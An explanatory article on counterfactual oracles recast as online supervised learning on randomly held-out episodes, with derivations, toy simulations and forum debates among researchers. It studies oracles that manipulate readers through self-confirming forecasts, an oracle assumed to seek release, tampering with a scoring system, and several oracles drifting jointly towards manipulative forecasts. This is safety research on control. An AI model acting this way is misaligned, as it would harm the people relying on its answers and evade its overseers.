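# Counterfactual oracles as online supervised learning on randomly held-out episodes

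## What a counterfactual oracle is

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed question-answering AI that is scored only on answers nobody reads. Most of the time, people read its answers and act on them. Occasionally, a random draw selects a question whose answer stays hidden from people, and a program later compares that answer with what happened. The system learns only from these hidden answers, so every answer it gives amounts to a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it.

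In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers still affect the world, because people act on them.

Suppose investors trust an oracle, and it forecasts that a company will fail by the end of the week. Lenders call in their loans, customers go elsewhere, and the company fails, though it would have survived if the forecast had been more optimistic. This is a *self-confirming prediction*, one that comes true because people read it. Training that rewards an oracle for matching the outcome rewards such a forecast as much as an honest one, and sometimes more.

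A prediction can also make itself false. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, asks how likely the predictions of an oracle with a large market following are to be self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling. For some questions, the user wants the prediction to defeat itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks, where a good warning leads people to prevent the predicted harm. An oracle that was penalized whenever a warning worked would learn to stop giving useful warnings.

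### The design, step by step

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke published their paper on the counterfactual oracle in 2017 and revised it in 2018. Armstrong announced the paper in a post titled *Oracle paper*, where he compares the task to a cryptography problem in which Alice needs her oracle to answer her questions without giving key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. One of the paper's two solutions limits how much information an answer can carry, and the other is the counterfactual oracle.

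One question, its answer and any scoring of that answer make up an *episode*, which runs as follows.

1. Alice asks a question about something that she will later be able to observe, such as a share price next Friday.
2. The oracle produces its answer, which goes into sealed storage before anyone has seen it.
3. A random device makes a draw. With a small probability ε, the *scoring probability*, it selects the episode for scoring.
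4. If the draw selects the episode, nobody reads the answer. Alice waits until Friday, and an automatic system compares the sealed answer with the actual price and pays out a reward. This is a *scored episode*. Armstrong's term is an "erasure event", because from Alice's side the answer has vanished.
5. If the draw does not select the episode, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then does Alice open the answer and use it. This is a *read episode*.

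A reader of the announcement objected that an oracle could give the same manipulative answer to every question, wait for Alice to read it, and collect the maximum reward afterwards. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before Alice reads anything, so the effects of her reading cannot increase it. The reader asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, and can both define it and train on it one episode at a time. This establishes what the reward covers, but it is harder to establish whether training on such a reward produces a system that cares about nothing beyond the episode.

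Alice also must not repeat a question when its answer is erased. If she read a second answer, it could change the price against which the system will score the first. Another reader proposed letting the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong was doubtful. With n questions, that oracle would be describing a world in which n erasures happened in a row, which has probability εⁿ. If ε is one in a hundred and there are five questions, that is one in ten billion. Alice would be very frustrated in that world, and her behaviour would affect every answer. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and keep the ban on asking twice.

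### The reward, and the answer that earns most

Armstrong and O'Rorke put the whole arrangement into one formula:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

- R is the reward for the episode.
- E is the event that the draw selects the episode for scoring, so that nobody reads the answer.
- I_E is the indicator of that event. It equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, which is how the formula gives zero reward in every read episode.
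- F is the outcome in question, still unknown when the oracle answers.
- o is the oracle's output, its answer.
- S is a scoring rule, a formula that turns an answer and an outcome into a number, with higher numbers for better answers.

The scoring rule has to be *proper*. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation (or its true probability, if the question asks for one). Under an improper rule, a forecaster can do better on average by shading its report. A simple proper rule for expectations is the quadratic score, which penalises an answer by the square of its error:

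S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

To see which answer earns the most, write 𝔼 for expected value and m for 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. Scoring happens with probability ε and the reward is otherwise zero, so the expected reward for answering o is

𝔼(R) = −ε · 𝔼[(F − o)² | E]

Now split the error F − o into (F − m) + (m − o) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because F − m has an expected value of zero by the definition of m. What remains is

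𝔼(R) = −ε · [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²]

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable the outcome is when nobody reads the answer, and it does not depend on o. The second term is the squared gap between the answer and m. It is zero when o = m and lowers the reward for any other o, so the best answer is m = 𝔼(F | E). The factor ε scales the reward without changing the best answer.

This derivation assumes that neither the draw nor the outcome of a scored episode depends on the oracle's answer. Quadratic scores are never above zero, and an episode whose answer is read gets exactly zero, so an oracle able to influence the draw would do best by making sure people read its answers. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, writes the second assumption as an equation in which the probability of each outcome, given the history and the erasure, is the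 same whatever the oracle predicted.

In an invented example, the company's shares will be worth 100 on Friday with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1 if no forecast is published, so the expected price is 94. Publishing a forecast below 50 starts a panic that sends the price to 0, while publishing a forecast of 50 or more has no effect. The table compares two possible answers under the quadratic score.

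| Answer | Expected score if people read it first | Expected score if it stays sealed |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | −324 | −324 |
| 0 | 0 | −9,160 |

If the oracle is scored on forecasts that people have read, a forecast of 0 that bankrupts the company scores higher than an honest forecast, because the value of a bankrupt company is perfectly predictable, unlike that of a healthy one. If the oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody has read, a forecast of 0 can't cause the bankruptcy and is just a very bad guess. With a 1 in 100 chance that an episode is held out (ε = 0.01), the expected reward over all episodes is −3.24 for answering 94 and −91.60 for answering 0.

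The oracle's best answer also depends on the penalty rule. If the penalty in this example were the absolute error, |F − o|, instead of its square, an answer of 94 would get an average penalty of 10.8 and an answer of 100 only 6. The oracle would therefore do best to report 100, which is the median price. Sealing the answer would still prevent the panic, but Alice would receive the median price instead of the expected price she asked for.

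*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result by tracing which parts of the world affect the reward. An ordinary oracle's answer influences its readers, who change the state of the world, which in turn affects the oracle's reward. In the counterfactual design, the state of the world after people have read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

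Armstrong adds that the counterfactual forecast is easier to interpret. Unlike the counterfactual forecast, a self-confirming forecast is defined in terms of itself, since it must be the best estimate of what happens once people have seen it. Several forecasts may meet this condition (94 and 0 both do in the example above), and predicting their values requires a very good understanding of the world. Armstrong also suggests producing both kinds of forecast and comparing them, since a wide gap suggests that the self-confirming forecast could be manipulative.

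The drawback is that the answer Alice reads describes a world in which she never opened it. This makes no difference when she asks about next week's weather, but it may make a large difference when she asks about the share price of a company whose investors all follow the oracle.

### Supervised, online and reinforcement learning

The formula defines what the oracle should maximise but not how to get a machine to do so. In practice, the method is machine learning, and three terms from that field recur throughout this subject.

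In *supervised learning*, a system learns from examples that each pair an input with the right answer, called a *label*. The input might be a company's accounts, and the label its share price a week later. A formula called the loss measures how far the system's output is from the label, and training adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, writes in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that people normally collect and label the data, train the system on it, and then deploy the result.

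In *online learning*, a system keeps learning from new examples while it is in use. According to *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016), such a system should improve with time and eventually outperform one that stopped learning at launch. It is also harder to test. Training on 70% of a stored dataset and testing on the other 30% measures how well a finished system performs, but doesn't show much about how the system will keep learning. Online learning from labelled examples is called *online supervised learning*.

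In *reinforcement learning*, the system takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The system gets no label showing the correct action, and it does not find out what reward other actions would have received. Training also ignores how the reward came about, so it reinforces an oracle's behaviour equally whether the oracle got its reward by forecasting a price well or by wrecking the company.

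Armstrong and O'Rorke's formula uses reinforcement learning terms, with the answer as an action and R as its reward. Christiano had earlier reached much the same setup by starting from supervised learning.

### How the idea developed

Christiano started from the problem of supervising machines that make too many decisions for a person to check. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* begins with three familiar arrangements, in which a system runs without human supervision, does what a human tells it, or runs by itself while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a person, who can take minutes or hours over the judgement, only if the coin comes up heads. Either way, the system predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin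 came up heads, and acts on that prediction. Because it cannot foresee the coin flip, it has to predict well on every such decision.

Christiano called this *counterfactual oversight*. It has the same structure as the oracle, but uses a human verdict where Armstrong and O'Rorke use a share price. Christiano had a different motive, which was mostly to use human attention more efficiently, so that one person could supervise many machines and think longer about each case. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a grant page, lists $50,000 for Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, to study the idea. In the second post, on training data, Christiano concedes that the scheme looks "kind of weird" but argues that it is close to the supervised systems people are likely to build anyway.

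The copies of these two posts on Arbital, a site that hosted explanatory articles, are undated. Christiano last edited the index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that both posts came before the 2017 paper.

The two lines of work met in 2019, when Christiano asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward function or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong answered on 3 May that a plain predictor would be enough. The predictor receives a record of past observations and predictions, with a special marker at each erasure, and must predict the next observation as if that marker had just appeared. This version has no reward, but the prediction is still about the world in which nobody reads it.

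*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates Armstrong's design as supervised training that never stops, on randomly selected episodes. An erasure just means that the current episode has been selected for training. Wei Dai published the post on 10 September 2019. He expected most regular readers of the forum to know the point already and wrote for newcomers, who had no clear conceptual explanation to turn to. Christiano's post on training data came closest, but it never uses the words "counterfactual oracle", so people searching for one idea would miss the other. When a reader later asked how the pieces fitted together, Dai explained that "counterfactual oversight", with or without the word "human" in the middle, is just another name for the idea of a human in the counterfactual loop.

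## The claim that the two procedures are the same

Dai's title equates counterfactual oracles with online supervised learning on randomly selected episodes. In the post itself, Dai claims only that the counterfactual oracle has certain "essential characteristics" when translated into machine learning, and he offers no proof. A commenter pointed out that people use "counterfactual oracle" for both a training method and the system it produces; the equivalence is between training methods.

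### Dai's characteristics

Dai lists three characteristics: supervised training, online learning, and random selection of training episodes. He treats independent labelling as a part of supervised training that people usually take for granted. It has its own row here because a stream of labelled examples can have the other three characteristics without it.

| Characteristic | What it requires | Matching part of the erasure design |
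|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A program measures the distance between the answer and a label, and training reduces that distance | The automatic system that computes S(F, o) |
| Independent labelling | The oracle's answer has no causal influence on the label | The sealed storage, which hides the answer until scoring |
| Online learning | The system keeps learning for as long as people use it | Scored episodes keep occurring among the read ones |
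| Random selection of training episodes | Chance decides, after the system has answered, whether the episode trains it | The draw with probability ε |

People can study a question and still label it independently of the oracle. Dai allows this, so an analyst who values a company to produce a label may read its accounts but not the oracle's valuation.

Online learning is the loosest match of the four. Armstrong and O'Rorke's formula, R = I_E · S(F, o), describes one episode and does not include learning. An oracle that already had the best answer to every question would maximise R without changing. Real systems start without those answers and the world changes, so anyone who builds the oracle with machine learning has to add a learning process.

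### The two procedures side by side

In the table below, q is the question, θ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ is the function that turns a question into an answer.

| Step | Erasure design | Online supervised learning on held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice asks q | Input q arrives |
| 2 | The oracle chooses an answer o, which goes into sealed storage | The model computes o = f_θ(q), which goes into sealed storage |
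| 3 | With probability ε, a random draw selects the episode for scoring | With probability ε, a random draw selects the episode for training |
| 4, if selected | Nobody reads o. The outcome F arrives and the oracle receives S(F, o) | Nobody reads o. The label F arrives, and a program computes the loss −S(F, o) and adjusts θ to reduce it |
| 5, if not selected | The oracle receives 0 and shuts down, then Alice reads o | θ stays as it is, and Alice reads o |

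The two procedures differ mainly in step 4, where the erasure design specifies what the oracle receives and the supervised procedure specifies how the oracle's parameters change.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), who invented the erasure design, tested it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* with a procedure very close to the one in the right-hand column (later citations spell the name O'Rorke). They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit, from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For example, if a company would earn 6 when nobody sees the forecast, the correct counterfactual forecast is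 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8.

Causal diagrams also show that a scored episode has the same causal structure as a supervised training example. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the two possible results of the draw "read mode" and "reward mode". In reward mode, when the episode is scored, the reward depends on the state of the world, which the answer cannot affect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws ordinary supervised learning with the same arrows as reward mode. The label and the answer both affect the score, and no arrow runs from the answer to the label.

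### Why the optimum and the gradients agree

The expected reward in the erasure design is an average over scored and read episodes:

𝔼[I_E · S] = ε · 𝔼[S | E] + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε · 𝔼[S | E]

The supervised procedure minimises the average loss on scored episodes, L(θ) = −𝔼[S | E]. If J(θ) is the expected reward of an oracle with internal numbers θ, then

J(θ) = −ε · L(θ)

Since ε is a positive constant, whatever value of θ makes J largest also makes L smallest. The same holds for the *gradient*, written ∇, which records how much a quantity changes as each internal number changes. Training usually works by *gradient descent*, a long series of small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss. Here

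∇J(θ) = −ε · ∇L(θ)

so the direction that raises the reward fastest is exactly the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With ε = 0.01, the reward gradient is a hundred times shorter, and a step size a hundred times larger would make up for it.

This holds for any scoring rule. The rule has to be proper only if Alice wants the best answer to be the expected outcome. But the result needs three premises: the draw does not depend on the answer, the answer does not affect the label, and the learner optimises one episode at a time.

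If the draw depended on the answer, the two procedures could have different optima. In the share-price example from the previous section, a forecast of 94 had an expected squared error of 324 and an expected reward of −3.24. A forecast of 100 has an expected squared error of 360. If forecasting 100 halved the chance that the episode is scored, to 1 in 200, its expected reward would be −1.80, and a reward-maximising oracle would prefer it. A supervised learner comparing average losses on scored episodes would still choose 94.

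The premise about labels shows up when we differentiate the expected score with respect to the answer. Let p(F | o) be the probability of outcome F when the oracle answers o. Then

d/do 𝔼[S(F, o)] = 𝔼[∂S/∂o] + Σ_F S(F, o) · dp(F | o)/do

The term 𝔼[∂S/∂o] is the gain from moving the answer closer to the outcome. The sum is the gain from changing the outcome itself, which creates the incentive to manipulate. Supervised learning computes only 𝔼[∂S/∂o] because it treats the label as a constant, while reward maximisation includes both terms. Sealing the answer makes p(F | o) the same for every o in a scored episode, so the sum is zero and the two calculations agree.

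Armstrong and O'Rourke write this condition as 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E), which covers only the average outcome. Alone, this is slightly too weak, because an answer that made the price less volatile without changing its average would still improve the quadratic score. Their reason for the condition, that nobody reads the answer, supports a stronger version in which the whole distribution stays the same. Armstrong used this version in 2019.

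The remaining premise is that the oracle maximises the reward of a single episode, which is how Armstrong defines it. A forecast that people read on Monday can bankrupt a company and so make Tuesday's share price very easy to predict. An agent that maximised its total reward over the week could gain from this if Tuesday's episode were scored. The supervised procedure, however, makes no adjustment for Monday's answer, because Monday's episode was not selected, and on Tuesday it adjusts θ only to fit Tuesday's label.

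It is not always obvious whether a learning algorithm works one episode at a time. In the comments on Dai's post, Ofer described an algorithm that scrambles all the model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them alone. The rule uses only the result of the current episode, but over a long enough run it tends to keep a model whose behaviour also brings about success in every later episode, by whatever means. Christiano replied that he would not call this algorithm episodic, since it optimises total performance and essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai asked how anyone could tell without simulating the algorithm. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm makes a policy with the worrying property more likely to emerge. He said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimising the reward of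 each episode. Ofer later agreed that his example does not carry over to gradient descent, though it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

The gradients are proportional when averaged over many episodes. Individual updates can differ, partly because some learning rules change the parameters even when the reward is zero.

### The oracle without a reward

In the original paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle as an agent and deliberately make worst-case assumptions about it. They suppose that at least one of its possible outputs would persuade people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. The design therefore has to make release worthless to the oracle, so the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

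Most of this apparatus has no counterpart in the supervised procedure, which has no reward for escaping and no reward of zero. The system also does not need to shut down before Alice reads the answer, as long as nothing from a read episode is used in training. One participant in a forum discussion of the paper called the zero rewards and the shutdown "over-engineering" for this reason. The supervised procedure keeps the sealed storage, the draw, the label and the comparison.

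Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in May 2019 with his sequence predictor, which has no utility function and predicts the next observation as if an erasure had just happened. He adds that the erasure marker does not have to be explicit, because a predictor with a causal model of the world can work out what would follow from an erasure.

This version differs from Dai's in its use of evidence. The sequence predictor's history includes read episodes, so its next counterfactual prediction might use a published forecast and the resulting price as evidence that a company has become more valuable. Dai's oracle trains only on scored episodes, although its designers could still include past events in the questions. Armstrong also leaves the designer to define the "best" prediction, so his version specifies what to predict but not how to train the predictor, while Dai's supplies the training method.

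A trained system may still behave like an agent even if we describe its training without mentioning a reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", most obviously after training, when the agent no longer receives rewards. The system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so the fiction can remain a good way to predict its behaviour. In his Arbital post on training data, Christiano describes the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly, whereas most researchers would say that it is solving a problem and that the evaluator provides helpful data. He thinks the choice of wording makes no technical difference to the system.

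### Procedures that are easy to confuse with it

When developers train a model once and then deploy it, the labels normally exist before anyone uses the model, so its answers cannot affect them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this a strict rule by training a predictor on a fixed dataset in a "consequence-invariant" way. No outcome of a deployed prediction may feed back into the current training run, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after deployment, but they may add later outcomes to a larger dataset for a future run.

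A counterfactual oracle breaks this rule because it takes labels from the period in which people are using it. It still serves much the same purpose, because nobody read the answers it learns from, so they couldn't influence anyone. The separation is incomplete because earlier answers that people did read may have changed the world that produces today's label, although the training does not reward the oracle for that. Learning during use exposes the oracle to this influence, but it also lets the oracle keep up with a changing world, which a model with fixed parameters cannot do.

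Updating on every outcome is also online supervised learning, but the labels are not independent of the forecasts. The company earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. If everyone reads every forecast and the system uses the latest profit as its next forecast, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 to 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 to 9.53. The forecasts climb towards 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. A counterfactual oracle would keep forecasting 6 and be wrong by 1.8 each time people read its answer. Updating on everything works better here for a user who only wants to know the company's profit when the forecast is published.

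It works less well when several forecasts can confirm themselves. In the share-price example, a system that starts near 94 and learns slowly will stay there, while one that starts at 30 will cause a panic that sends the price to 0, and its forecasts will then move down towards 0. Armstrong also found that a system might give one self-confirming forecast in even-numbered hours and another in odd-numbered hours, and every outcome would then support the false belief that the hour matters. Christiano was less worried, and told Dai that training probably did not need to concentrate on erasures, since it only searches for the settings that best fit data already gathered.

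Reinforcement learning on answers that people have read, by contrast, searches for the answers that score best. In the share-price example, a reinforcement learner that starts at 94 and happens to try 0 will receive a higher reward for it, and training will make that answer more common. Nothing pushed the updating system that started at 94 towards 0. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, attributes the danger to this freedom to pick among self-fulfilling answers. A counterfactual oracle may also use reinforcement learning, but only on answers that nobody read.

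### Whether the idea is original

If a counterfactual oracle is just a form of supervised learning, Armstrong and O'Rorke may seem to have invented very little. Michaël Trazzi argued this in a forum discussion with Dai. He said that a design whose oracle gives the best answers from its first day assumes that someone has already solved the hard problem, and the rest of the design only explains how to consult the oracle. A real oracle has to learn, and if ε is tiny, it gets useful feedback so rarely that it may happen to produce a harmful message before it learns anything. Trazzi concluded that online learning would be neither workable nor safe. The remaining option is to train the oracle in isolation and then deploy it with its parameters more or less fixed, which people already do.

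Dai suggested combining the two by training the oracle beforehand until it is useful, then using online learning to keep up with later changes. He conceded that this combination was probably not original either, but one rule did seem new to him. In any episode from which the oracle will learn, no human and no other system it could exploit may see the answer until the episode is over. Trazzi agreed. He also withdrew the general claim that online learning would fail, and limited it to cases where ε is about as small as the chance of producing an escape message at random.

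Dai's answer seems right, and it shows how narrow the new part is. Hiding the answer matters only when the label comes later and people could act on the answer in the meantime, as with a share price. Christiano's post on training data includes random selection and continued learning, but not hiding the answer. He was concerned with data that go out of date and with *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

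Christiano himself asked whether his scheme was original, and the question did not trouble him. He expected the full procedure to be overkill in most cases, and said he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training examples. He explains in the Arbital post that he studied it to find out in advance whether today's methods would break down in very powerful systems. Stale data, spurious correlations and the cost of human supervision are manageable now, but any of them might become much worse. If an extreme version of supervised learning can handle them without too much overhead, then people will probably find some practical solution, even if they never use that one. Studying the scheme also changed his mind about training processes that involve humans. He had expected that they could never be part of the definition of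 correct behaviour for a sophisticated AI, and could only give it extra information about goals defined in another way. Counterfactual oversight largely removed the narrow versions of that worry, though he thought many closely related problems remained open.

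## Labels that the answer cannot change

Dai's rule that nobody may see a scored answer until the episode is over has one purpose, which is to keep the answer from influencing the label. As a formula, independent labelling means that

P(F = f | E, o) = P(F = f | E, o′)

for every outcome f and every pair of answers o and o′, given the same question and the same history. Once the draw has selected an episode for scoring, each outcome has the same probability whatever answer is in sealed storage.

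The condition requires that the answer have no causal effect on the label. A good oracle's answers still correlate with outcomes even if nobody reads them, since companies with weak accounts get gloomy forecasts and also tend to fail. That correlation is harmless, and the oracle would be useless without it. The test for influence is whether changing the answer alone would change the probabilities of the outcomes. If the labelling is independent, a technician could secretly replace a sealed forecast of 94 with a forecast of 0, and the probabilities of Friday's prices would stay exactly the same.

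People may know everything about the episode except the oracle's answer. Suppose depositors learn that a central bank has asked an oracle whether a certain lender will survive the month. The question alone may make them panic, and the lender may fail. The label is still independent of the answer, because the panic would have been the same whatever the oracle answered. Leaks that vary with the answer can break this independence. If the sealed file is larger when the forecast is alarming, anyone who can see the file size learns something about the answer and may act on it.

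People also have to produce the label without consulting the answer. Suppose, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, that the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work. It can learn from a scored episode only if someone then tests the treatment. If doctors test only the treatments that the oracle recommends, they have to read the answer to decide whether to run the test. They need another way to decide, such as a standing plan to test the treatment in every scored episode.

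### Several oracles at once

The condition covers one oracle at a time, so a second oracle can defeat the purpose of the design even when the condition holds. If E₁ and E₂ are the events that the first and second oracles' answers stay hidden, Alice wants 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when she reads neither answer. But the first oracle forecasts 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected outcome when she may read the second oracle's answer. This is the formal reason for the ban on asking again after an erasure.

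In a forum discussion of the design, one participant described a case in which everyone follows the rules. Several groups each build a counterfactual oracle for the same market and make their own random draws, so when one group seals its forecast, the others' forecasts are still in circulation. The participant expected the oracles to learn from one another and eventually make manipulative predictions.

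A calculation with the fictional company from the previous section supports this. The company earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast if somebody does. Suppose two oracles cover it, each with a scoring probability of 0.01. In 99% of the episodes that train one oracle, the public reads the other oracle's forecast. If both currently forecast x, the average label is

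0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

The forecasts stop changing when this average equals x, at about 10.4. Neither oracle can influence its own label in a scored episode, yet both end up close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. If the two groups shared one draw and sealed both forecasts together, both oracles would learn to forecast 6.

### The error that remains when people read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a row of 26 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marked the company, so the network could learn only one number per company. The correct number was the company's baseline profit, b, which ranged from 0 to 25.

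A perfect network forecasts b. If people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b and its squared error is 0.09b². The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, which makes the mean squared error on read episodes about 19.1. More training cannot reduce this error. The forecast is exactly right for the company with a baseline of 0 and too low by 7.5 for the company with a baseline of 25.

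A learner trained on forecasts that people have read would end up with no error, because it would settle on the only self-confirming forecast for each company, which is 1.75 times the company's baseline (10.5 for a baseline of 6). Publishing that forecast makes the company richer, so sealing the answers prevents no harm here. The experiment confirms that the network learns what the design is supposed to teach it, but gives no reason to use the design.

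### A simulation in which the training data matter more

Armstrong's 2019 simulation uses a harder environment. On each turn, the oracle forecasts a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a random number whose average and spread both depend on x. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, equal the average outcome they produce. The outcomes move a learner towards 4 when its forecasts are near 4, but away from −2 when they are near −2. Outcomes have no noise for forecasts below −2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for forecasts between −2.5 and 1. Above 1, the standard deviation equals the forecast, so a forecast of 4 gives outcomes with a variance of 16. Armstrong also gave the oracle a perfect score for forecasts in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent tampering with the scoring system.

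He tested four learners, each for 10,000 turns. The simplest starts at a random point and then always forecasts the average of the outcomes so far, ignoring its own influence on them. Of 1,000 runs, 69.3% ended at 4 and the other 30.7% got stuck at the lower limit of −5. Where it ended seems to have depended on where it started, since 70% of the allowed range lies above −2 and 30% below. Its forecasts were worse at the end than in the early turns, when it was still learning.

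The counterfactual learner uses the same averaging rule but updates only on erased turns, which make up 10% of the total. On those turns the program publishes 0 instead of the forecast, and outcomes have a mean and variance of 1. The learner's forecast quickly converged to 1.

| Learner | Final forecast | Expected squared error when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
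| Tries 11 whole numbers, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Tries 101 values, a tenth apart, then repeats the best | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Averages outcomes of erased turns only | 1 | 2 |

Armstrong reports that the counterfactual learner's loss converges to zero, but this leaves out the noise. The expected squared error on an erased turn is 1 + (x − 1)², so even a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Omitting this constant does not change the best forecast, but it makes the result look too good next to the 16 and the 9, which include noise. The fair figure to compare with them is the 2 in the table. On Armstrong's curve, publishing a forecast of 1 leads to outcomes with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is (2 − 1)² + 1 = 2.

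The counterfactual learner therefore gives much better published forecasts than the learner that averages everything, using a tenth of the data. That result depends on the shape of the curve, and the result was the opposite for the 26 companies. It also depends on the 0 that Armstrong publishes on erased turns. If he had published 3, the labels would have been just as independent of the forecast, but the learner would have converged to about 4.3. Independence stops the oracle from choosing among possible worlds, but it does not determine which world the designers have asked about.

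### Whether the answers need to be hidden

Christiano doubts that they do. He argues that in ordinary machine learning, developers gather data while people are already using the model, along with other models, and then search for the parameters that best predict those data. Developers score every candidate set of parameters on the same fixed data. A candidate can't score better because of outcomes it would have caused if people had been using it, since they were using something else. Christiano accepts that repeating this procedure leads to a self-confirming forecast, and asks why that would be bad. He wants to get useful work out of machine learning without introducing powerful optimisation that works against people, and he sees no such optimisation here.

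Armstrong examined the idea using the learner that forecasts the average of past outcomes. Let μ(z) be the average outcome when people read a forecast of z, and suppose that

μ(z) = −z³ + 1.5z

Forecasts of 0, 0.707 and −0.707 each lead to an outcome equal to the forecast. A forecast of 0.1 leads to an outcome of 0.149, which moves the average further from 0. A forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.688, which moves the average back towards 0.707. The learner therefore leaves 0 and settles at 0.707 or −0.707, depending on its early data. If outcomes are noisier at one of these two points, the learner is slightly more likely to end up at the other, because an extreme outcome can push the average out of the noisier region. Armstrong judged this tendency very weak and concluded that the learner does not minimise its errors.

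He also considered a forecast whose digits encode a computer program that makes the forecast come true, along with a convincing argument for running it. This forecast confirms itself, but changing almost any digit would garble the message. Almost no starting point leads to this forecast, so a learner that moves by averaging would be very unlikely to find it.

Armstrong later withdrew this argument. When a reader asked whether he had gone back to thinking that oracles need the counterfactual design, he answered "Basically, yes." He now thought that all self-confirming oracles have problems and that there are smoother routes to manipulation than he had allowed for. *Predicting perverse donors* describes one. Ordinary stock market forecasts change people's behaviour a little, so a predictor that learns which of its forecasts come true gradually gains experience in influencing its readers, even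 if it is unlikely to jump from a long record of ordinary forecasts to a highly manipulative one. A forecast of zero profit, for instance, may persuade shareholders to close the company.

The same post gives an example of a small influence moving a forecast a long way. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the donation. Whatever the prediction, the donor will tear up the cheque and write one for £1 less than predicted. The only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on the original cheque. A counterfactual oracle would predict £1,000,000 for both donors and be wrong by £1. According to the post, though, real donors rarely behave like this, and in practice self-confirming forecasts are probably not very far from what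 would have happened anyway.

Christiano's argument and Armstrong's worry are compatible. Fitting past data does not search for the forecast with the smallest error. In the simulation it ended at 4 and −5, with expected squared errors of 16 and 9, although a forecast of −2 would have had an error of 1. Fitting past data also doesn't prevent forecasts from drifting somewhere bad. Sealing the answers removes the drift but introduces error on read episodes.

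### Performative prediction

Economists debated whether a forecast could stay correct after it was made public long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Heitzig credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with proving in 1954 that such forecasts exist, in reply to claims that they were impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its name in machine learning. It calls a prediction *performative* if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes a default more likely.

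Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a forecaster. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use generates, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when each is scored on the data that its own use would generate. Christiano's procedure trains a model toward stability, while reinforcement learning with a reward given after people have read the answer trains it toward optimality.

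They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 0.70 if the forecast is a neutral 0.50, and rises by 0.02 for every 0.10 added to the forecast. The table treats the neutral forecast as equivalent to no forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast | True chance once people have read it | Expected squared error |
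|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Repeated retraining on read forecasts (stable) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Maximising the score on read forecasts (optimal) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

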